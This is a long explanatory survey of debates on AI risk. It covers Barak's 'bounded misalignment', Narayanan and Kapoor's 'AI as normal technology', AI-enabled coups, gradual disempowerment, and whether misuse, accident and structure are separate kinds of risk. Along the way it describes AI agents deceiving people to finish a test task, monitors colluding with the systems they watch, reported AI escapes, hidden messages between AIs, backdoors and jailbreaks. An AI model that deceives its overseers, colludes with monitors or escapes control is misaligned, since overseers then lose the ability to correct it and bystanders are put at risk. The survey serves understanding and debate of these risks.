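The distinction determines whether AI systems can monitor one another. Suppose one AI agent writes software and another checks it for sabotage. If each is only trying to do its own job, perhaps badly, they have no shared purpose that would lead them to collude, so adding monitors helps. If one monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, three that fail independently miss 0.2³ = 0.8% of them, while three that collude with the agent miss all of them. Even without collusion, the true figure may lie between these two, because copies of the same model can miss the same actions.

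Bounded misalignment would also mean that developers needn't trust weaker models more than stronger ones. Someone who fears scheming may want to use an old, simple model to monitor another system, although it may not be capable enough to interpret what that system does. On Barak's view, the monitor can be stronger than the system it monitors.

Barak admits that he has neither defined the term precisely nor proved that it fits current models, and that the pattern may not last. Three kinds of evidence would count against his view: models that secretly pursue goals unrelated to their tasks, monitors that collude with the systems they watch, and misalignment that grows as capabilities improve. He uses a differential equation to model the last possibility. In it, misalignment either grows or shrinks as AI systems help to build their successors, since it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. If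 it grew by 10% with each generation, it would be about 2.6 times as high after ten generations, while shrinking by 10% each time would leave about a third of it. Barak is optimistic that careful work can make it shrink, but says this "remains to be seen".

The agent in the British test fits Barak's description in one respect, because it deceived people to complete the challenge it had been given. But the test also shows that bounded misalignment can still put bystanders at risk. The person maintaining the software had no part in the challenge but became an obstacle to it. Barak himself warns that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm once people use AI where the stakes are high.

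The escapes and coordinated cyberattacks that Bengio reported to the UN in September 2026 could be more serious for his argument. These incidents still fit the pattern if the agents escaped to finish an assigned task, but if the agents were working together towards some other goal, the incidents are the kind of evidence he said would count against him.

Scheming is also hard to rule out, because the better a model is at it, the less people can conclude from finding no sign of it. Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training, to catch scheming while they are still bad at hiding it. This should work if scheming develops gradually, but it offers less protection if a model learns to understand its situation before it has any reason to misbehave, as Alex does in Cotra's story.

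Barak and Christiano therefore agree about much of what today's models do wrong, but differ on whether the next few generations will fail in the same way. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that better grading of AI answers will help for a few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### AI as normal technology

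In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the focus on superintelligence and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and think people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Their argument starts with the long path from a new capability to its effects on society. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. After Edison's first central power station opened, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor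 cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it useless as an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep organisations cautious.

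They also separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. An AI system can be very capable without having much power, if people limit what it can access. (Narayanan's October 2026 appearance on The Ezra Klein Show was titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.) Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead give each system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-outs.

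Their treatment of the main risks follows from this.

| Risk | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Similar to accidents with other technologies | Commercial pressure, with safety rules to fill the gaps |
| Arms races | An old problem that differs by industry | Rules that make companies pay for poor safety |
| Misuse | A model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one | Protection at the point of attack, such as email filters and screening of DNA orders |
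| Catastrophic misalignment | By far the most speculative risk | The same protections, plus monitoring and tests for deception |
| Systemic risks, such as inequality and surveillance | More important than the catastrophic risks if AI is normal, though unlikely to be existential | Stronger democratic institutions, a free press and fair labour markets |

In discussing arms races, Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Uber, whose fatal crash Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced partly to competitive pressure, had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, by contrast, it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, but they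 leave out military AI, one of the hardest cases.

On misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a persuasive email. The chatbot cannot tell whether the email is an advertisement or an attempt to steal passwords. A chatbot that refused all such requests would be useless for honest work, so the paper places the main defences in email systems, browsers and staff training.

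### Is misalignment only a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show that the risk is really zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends largely on events that have yet to happen.

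In the best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources, including those people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such power to a system that takes orders so literally. They argue that if it were sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible, it would ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down.

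This is a good reply to the worry about an AI that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the worry about Alex, which understands what people want and does it while they can still correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a model's internals and better AI also helps to detect deceptive AI. The second advantage depends on something like Barak's claim that monitors won't collude.

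A speculative risk can still be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assumptions behind the takeover argument are true, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they are. The overall risk is 10%, the same as if everyone were sure it was 10%. But more research is more valuable when the risk is uncertain in this way, and astronomers did keep watching the asteroid YR4. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. Their case against acting sooner rests partly on a separate principle, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject.

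### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies try to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build capable models for such limits to last. The limits also create single points of failure. A defence that relies on keeping a model secret fails once the model leaks, and when most software depends on the same few models, a single flaw exposes all of that software.

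They propose many measures that make sense whether or not superintelligence is coming, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and more technical expertise in government. But they also favour competition and openly released models, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

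The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is really normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of cybersecurity. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited most, because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the upper hand for a period in the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids could be in a similar position now.

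For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the steps after a would-be attacker gets advice from a chatbot. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. Restrictions on models may help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

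"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The US federal government has become bad at providing these, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies alone. This is also a weakness of the paper's proposal, because if resilience is the main defence and governments don't build it, society has neither resilience nor restrictions.

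A deeper problem is that resilience depends on someone surviving to recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack and improve its defences before the next one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no one would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. Resilience can still help by preventing weaker systems from doing serious damage, but it can't replace control over a system able to defeat every defence at once. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no such system will arrive in the period they are planning for.

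### Slow adoption and human control in late 2026

The broad economic evidence so far fits their forecast. Thompson observed in May 2026 that growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay, warns against reading too much into this, since effects that start gradually need not stay gradual. Electricity also spread slowly, but AI might improve its own design, which electricity could not do.

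The exception is the field that builds AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan told machine learning researchers that their community was the first to face the question of how to adapt, because AI was advancing very rapidly at software engineering and AI research. This exception matters more for safety than employment statistics do. In Christiano's scenario, the agents take over the company that built them, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms makes no difference. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that attackers who want to misuse a technology don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

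Their view of safety therefore depends on human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, along with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which successive AI systems help to build their successors until one deceives its makers. The escapes Bengio described are also evidence against easy control. Containment is one of the basic methods that Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on, and it failed at leading companies, which ought to be among the most capable of doing it well. Those companies ran agents before putting adequate controls in place, so better permissions and monitoring could still help.

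The two researchers' position on self-improvement has also shifted. In the 2025 guide they said they had written little about AI improving itself because they thought it wouldn't lead to superintelligence. In their view, the main limits on an AI system's power were outside it, in laws, organisations and the physical world, and a better design could not remove them. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement, though the possibility did not worry him much.

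In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a new research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They still think institutions will set the pace of change, and that resilience "must become central" among the defences against AI risks. They describe alignment as one of a broad set of defences.

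They doubt that an explosion in AI research is imminent because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as refuting a conjecture in geometry, and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. One test is weak evidence about models released after it, and the group plans to repeat it regularly. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, Christiano's timetable will look more plausible, but people will still dispute whether AI that can do research can be kept from gaining power.

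## The case for weighting concentrated human power and gradual decline

That dispute is about whether people can keep AI under control. Some researchers worry at least as much about AI that people do control. In their scenarios, most or all of humanity ends up powerless even if no AI system rebels.

This case combines two claims. The first is that a few people may use obedient AI to seize power, and the second is that whole societies may lose control of their future without anyone intending it, even if everyone obeys the law. Both rest on the observation that powerful people have always needed the cooperation of others, which AI may make unnecessary.

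### Seizing power without helpers

Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups (2025) starts from the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. Soldiers and officials have to follow orders and most citizens have to comply, and any of them can obstruct a plot. Troops can stay in their barracks or refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall or resign, and employees can warn the press.

If AI systems do this work, nobody is left who can refuse to do it. Forethought describes three ways AI could concentrate power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and the government later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself, which would give it a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that no opponent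 could match. If AI also does an AI company's research, few people would be able to notice what the next system is learning to do.

Barak's version of this worry concerns the civil service. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he points out that authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, 1% of the population served as informants for the secret police, the Stasi, in addition to its full-time staff. The Soviet KGB repeatedly purged its own ranks to keep them loyal. AI could give a government many agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. Barak thinks this would not require advances in robotics, because the state already has a monopoly on violence. People would still have to make the arrests, but that might be a weak check, since an officer with a plausible warrant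 for one person never sees the list of opponents the name came from.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives several reasons to take the danger of concentrated power seriously in the United States. The laws that limit government power don't account for AI that can identify anonymous people or make high-stakes decisions about millions of them. Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. And if only a few people have access to the most advanced models, they may gain a large political advantage over everyone else.

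One response is to build AI that refuses to take part in a power grab. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, has a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but expects this defence to fail. An AI system in a classified setting sees only what its users show it, so it often can't tell whether its task is part of a power grab, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armed forces also want predictable systems and will press for models that seldom refuse. Barak also doesn't want AI to have the autonomy it would need to resist. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks improved civil liberties in the United States, but he would not want an AI that decides for itself when to leak secrets.

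He would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee the government. An AI monitor can read every document, and its operators can erase its memory, so it could see more classified material than any human inspector. This seems a sound use of AI, but it only works while courts and legislatures can compel the government to hand over the documents, and a leader who is already ignoring the courts could ignore the monitor too.

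A commenter on Forethought's report pointed out that anyone who attempts such a coup also makes it easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters have to trust their AI systems to use force, and they can't easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Nobody plans gradual decline, so it needs a different explanation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

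In the superintelligence case, harm spreads from a single source that can disrupt almost every important system, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disrupt a particular part of society, such as a market, an election or a power grid. Society partly recovers from many of these shocks, but they also amplify one another, and society becomes more fragile over the long run.

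Small harms could add up to a sudden collapse once they pass a threshold. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass under increasing pressure, which holds until it shatters. To use invented numbers, a major cyberattack on a healthy society might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing its collapse. After years of mass unemployment, disinformation and failing public services, the same attack might have a 1 in 10 chance, which is 100 times greater. If the society then collapsed after such an attack, its earlier decline would be most of the explanation.

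Her own scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices, from mirrors to refrigerators, have become entry points for criminals. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

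Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and countries with crises of their own can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most classifications would split this catastrophe into separate risks. The cyberattack would count as misuse, the unemployment as a systemic risk and the surveillance as a violation of rights, and none of these would look existential on its own. Kasirzadeh argues that when social and existential risks have separate frameworks, nobody monitors how they combine. She would keep central oversight of the most advanced AI and add a network of monitoring bodies for different sectors. These bodies would share data to find risks that span sectors,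 much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

The weakest part of the scenario is its last step, the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also doesn't measure how much trust or employment a society can lose before it becomes dangerously fragile, and until someone does, nobody can say when her monitors should give a warning.

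### How people could become unnecessary

Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which they keep working, perhaps better than ever, but no longer serve people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. This second, implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

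**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Businesses provide what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex jobs, but AI may be able to do those jobs too. Competition would then push companies to automate, as in Critch and Russell's production web. People would have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, and the resulting skill shortage would make automation more necessary.

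Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If their total income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, for example, their share of income falls from 100% to 10%, and most production then serves other purposes. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

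**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and consume culture, so an idea that is bad for people could persist without people to spread it. AI can also test huge numbers of messages to find the ones that best exploit human weaknesses, which leaves societies less time to learn to resist each new kind of manipulation.

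Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads easily through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Even models from other companies will now adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. The persona has done little harm, but it has persisted without anyone designing it to.

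**The state.** Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which is one reason they have educated them and given them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI police and soldiers would remove leaders' fear of mutiny, and might detect unrest early enough to prevent any effective protest. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need AI just to understand the rules they live under. These changes would remove mostly the same checks on power as a coup, but leaders may make them merely because AI is cheaper or because rival countries are doing the same.

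The comparison with oil is suggestive but limited. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But the Norwegian state still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet shown whether democracy can last when the state needs none of these things.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

Relying on one of the three systems to keep another in check can give the first more power over people. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the economic problem but makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. The government would control its citizens' livelihoods, and they would have less to withhold from it. Similarly, a state that protects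 people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they can read.

Influence can also spread harm from one system to another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could use theirs to win lighter regulation and make replacing people seem normal, and then earn more money to spend on further influence. All of this could happen without a conspiracy, because companies want profits, states want to keep up with rivals, and many people enjoy talking to a patient chatbot.

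Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure and slow the decline. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers could measure how many major business decisions AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support human participation. But each safeguard reduces some of the benefits of AI, so people have a reason to evade it. A country that adopts strict rules alone may also fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the decline.

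They attach no probability to their argument, but they quote Critch, who wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He expected the deaths to come from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Few others give a probability nearly that high. The argument for a loss of influence is stronger than the one for extinction, because extinction also requires that people fail to protect even their supply of food, water and air.

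### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak doesn't choose between these stories. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines looking back on a disastrous transition to advanced AI and sorts the possible explanations into five families, which can overlap:

- catastrophic misuse, mainly through cyberattacks or CBRN weapons
- misalignment and loss of control
- concentration of power among a few people, through extreme inequality or an authoritarian takeover
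- a geopolitical shift that lets authoritarian countries dominate democracies
- a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event or cause explains the outcome

He guesses that if things do go badly, it will be through a hot mess. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended. Several of the other dangers could make the world less stable without any one of them causing a catastrophe. Minor AI accidents could spread fear, and inequality could weaken social cohesion. Public policy might swing between reckless deployment and panicked restriction, so that society misses out on self-driving cars while armies rush to adopt autonomous weapons. Nuclear powers might fear that AI defences will soon make their arsenals useless, which would give them a reason to use the weapons before that happens.

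In one of his examples, people blame AI for large job losses, and their opposition slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the public release of new models, which then serve only national security and the laboratories' own research. Rumours spread about what these secret systems can do. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

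The story includes misuse, inequality, misalignment and an arms race, and removing any one of them might have prevented the war. That is a good reason to reduce moderate harms even when they don't look catastrophic. The story also shows how a response to one danger can worsen another, since the ban on public releases drives the most powerful AI into secrecy.

The guess itself is harder to assess because Barak describes the hot mess as a catch-all, a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above". A category that includes every unforeseen combination will seem more likely than a precisely defined one. Almost any historical disaster has many causes, so whether it counts as a hot mess depends largely on how big a part one cause can play before the case is excluded. His guess also applies only if the outcome is bad, and he thinks a good outcome is more likely.

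### Would people correct course?

The obvious objection to the slow scenarios is that people will resist them. Barak makes this point about the fear of a "permanent underclass", people whose labour has lost its value and who can never rise. He thinks such an underclass couldn't last in a democracy. Few American politicians in either party are committed to completely free markets, and voters on both sides dislike AI. If AI causes widespread economic pain, the government will have to respond, although a hasty policy may be a bad one. This argument assumes that elections still decide who governs, which would no longer be true after a coup.

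Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops the objection further, criticising Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating people as passive onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. The European Union, for example, may cushion job losses better than the United States.

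The history is only somewhat reassuring. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage. Strikes and tax revolts work best while employers and governments still depend on people, so people have a much better chance of resisting successfully if they start early than if they wait for the worst effects.

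Jedlička does not conclude that the future will be peaceful, either. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. He imagines one political bloc whose jobs and wealth depend on AI and another that has lost work or independence to it. Resistance might lead to violent conflict instead of a quiet decline, which would look much more like Barak's hot mess.

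A related objection is that slow problems leave time to respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues that by the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes visible, it may be too late to stop, whereas people would see a gradual decline as it happened. They would understand the problem better than they do now and could use powerful AI to help solve it. He infers that researchers can leave most work on gradual decline for later.

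That inference assumes the warning signs will be clear. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic research, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so someone watching only wages would feel reassured until shortly before the collapse. This is a reason for caution about the healthy wages and employment that Thompson observed in May 2026, although they also fit a world in which AI simply makes workers more productive. Even if people notice a problem, they may respond slowly. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change, and fears that AI, like climate change, could be diffuse, politically contested and "gradual until it is not".

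### Does the slow route need misaligned AI?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He considers the three systems in turn.

- **Economy:** People who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their property. Some will own shares in AI companies, and aligned AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it.
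- **Culture:** AI may produce most content, but people with money still decide what to buy. Those who choose things that are good for them will visibly do better, and others will copy them.
- **State:** Ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but it is unclear how presidents and company heads would lose theirs. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, truthful AI can warn them of the danger and help them to reach an agreement.

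Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though alignment has been solved.

In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argues that a government's AI might be aligned with the government as an institution and not with any person in it. Officials would keep their titles and approve whatever the system recommended. He compares them to the British monarch, who now has little say in how much revenue the tax authority collects in the monarch's name or how the government spends it. Kulveit also doubts that owning shares is safe, because it is hard to hold a reliable stake in an economy that is changing so quickly, and property rights depend on a state that will enforce them. People who live entirely on investments may have no way to recover if they lose them, unlike people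 who can still work.

Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers more peacefully, with those examples in mind. This history supports Kulveit's point that someone can hold a title without power, but not the idea that rulers gradually lose it without noticing.

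Davidson also tries to make the best case for the view he criticises. In his scenario, AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power. They give their owners a little of what the owners want and divert more than 99% of the value they create to worthless projects of their own. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind competitors, so almost everyone uses them. People then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and companies sell AI that flatters customers instead of warning them. Rival countries can't verify each other's AI, so they can't agree to stop. Davidson finds this coherent but doubts that culture would change so radically. He also suspects that such partial misalignment wouldn't last. Millions of reasonably well-aligned AI systems could work on fixing the remaining misalignment, and if the systems were misaligned badly enough to sabotage that work, the danger would be the familiar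 one of an AI takeover.

He then asks whether the same thing could happen even if alignment were solved, and finds the case more convincing than he expected. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but not sell it, because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. They might even come to believe that their flattering products are honest. He still thinks this is unlikely, since companies need accurate answers for much of their work and their employees would want truthful AI for themselves.

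Even if Davidson is right, the slow route remains dangerous. If it leaves a few people in charge, it belongs in the same category as a coup, although nobody broke the law or set out to seize power. Their rule might be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, and AI police that never mutiny would make it harder to end. To keep wealth spread widely, Davidson suggests that governments tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the interest. This income wouldn't depend on the government's generosity each year, but people would still need a government willing to protect their property from those with far more power.

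## Whether misuse, accident and structure are separate kinds of risk

If Davidson is right about gradual disempowerment, it needs no category of its own. Other researchers have similar doubts about the older categories of misuse, accident and structure. The question is partly practical. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, plan one set of measures against misuse and another against misalignment. If these are one problem, separate teams may duplicate each other's work, and a danger that fits neither category may get no attention.

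### When AI agents carry out the misuse

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. So far, people who misuse AI have mostly asked it for instructions or code and done the rest themselves, but an AI agent can do the rest too. Suppose one agent takes over a bank's computers because a criminal told it to, and another does so for a purpose of its own. Both look for weak passwords, copy themselves to other machines and cover their tracks. They differ only in where the aim came from, and Ngo doubts that people should classify threats by this difference.

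He also argues that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up working on many of the same technical problems as someone trying to prevent misalignment.

| Problem in misalignment | Counterpart in misuse | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI does | Monitoring what users do with it | Much of the same monitoring system |
| Detecting a deceptive AI, which behaves well until it switches to a different policy | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model | Certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour |
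| Stopping AIs from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer forbade | An input makes an AI do something bad |

Misuse and misalignment overlap especially closely in cases of deception and backdoors. An employee who secretly trains a model to serve them, creating one of the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about, is misusing the technology, and the resulting model is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers "deliberately engineered misalignment" in its chapter on misalignment, where the company argues that the risk from it is low. A researcher who finds a hidden trigger may be unable to tell whether somebody planted it, and will want to remove it either way.

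Monitoring carries over less well from misuse to cases where the model itself is the problem. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of what a person misusing it is doing, but it may mislead whoever reads it when the model is the problem.

Ngo also objects that each category combines threats that need opposite policies. People usually discuss bioweapons as misuse by terrorists, and conclude that developers shouldn't release powerful models for anyone to download. But he thinks military programmes probably build most of the worst bioweapons. A state will have powerful AI whatever developers release, so restricting releases does little to stop it, while open models could help everyone else build defences. Someone who worries mainly about states might want more open models. Misalignment threats vary just as much, from a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas to one that a company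 has deployed to a million people or one that runs throughout a major military.

Ngo would ask instead who is trying to gain power, and on what scale. He defines a misaligned coalition as a group of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. He argues that it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. People who worry about small coalitions fear that AI will spread too widely, and those who worry about large ones fear that it will be too centralised. Ngo suspects that Democrats worry more about small coalitions and Republicans more about large ones, and he wants a shared framework so that AI safety doesn't split along party lines.

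The idea fits a coup well, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether the plotters are using their AI systems or the other way round. It also covers a developer who intends the harm, a case with no clear place in Google DeepMind's scheme. But it leaves out harm that involves no grab for power, such as an honest mistake or the gradual automation in Critch and Russell's production web. Who is in charge also sometimes matters, because the police can arrest or deter human leaders, but if an AI is leading, arresting its helpers may change little. Ngo says he doesn't yet have a clear classification of coalitions.

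### Dangers that people knew about

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when developers should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He expects something in between, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He expects developers to deploy AI recklessly if they are not regulated, as he would with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. Krueger therefore considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

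Rohin Shah replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

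Part of this disagreement is about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another participant, found it natural to say that someone who drove with their eyes closed on a dare had "accidentally" crashed into a shop. He also defended the distinction behind the word. If an AI kills everyone, either the people who switched it on wanted that or they didn't. This is worth stating because Byrnes found that people new to the subject kept assuming he meant a deliberate massacre, even after he had corrected them many times.

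Rob Bensinger made the same distinction and offered a rule for mixed cases. If a would-be dictator builds an AI and fails to align it, the result counts as an accident, because the dictator's plans make no difference to the outcome. Byrnes conceded that some cases fit neither term. If two countries order their AI systems to win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire, the systems have done what their designers wanted, and neither country has to be a "bad actor".

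Lawyers use a finer scale. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might happen (recklessness), or fail to see a danger they should have seen (negligence). Only a harm that nobody could have expected is an accident in Krueger's sense. Much of what worries him is recklessness. The scale helps assign blame but is less useful for deciding what to fix.

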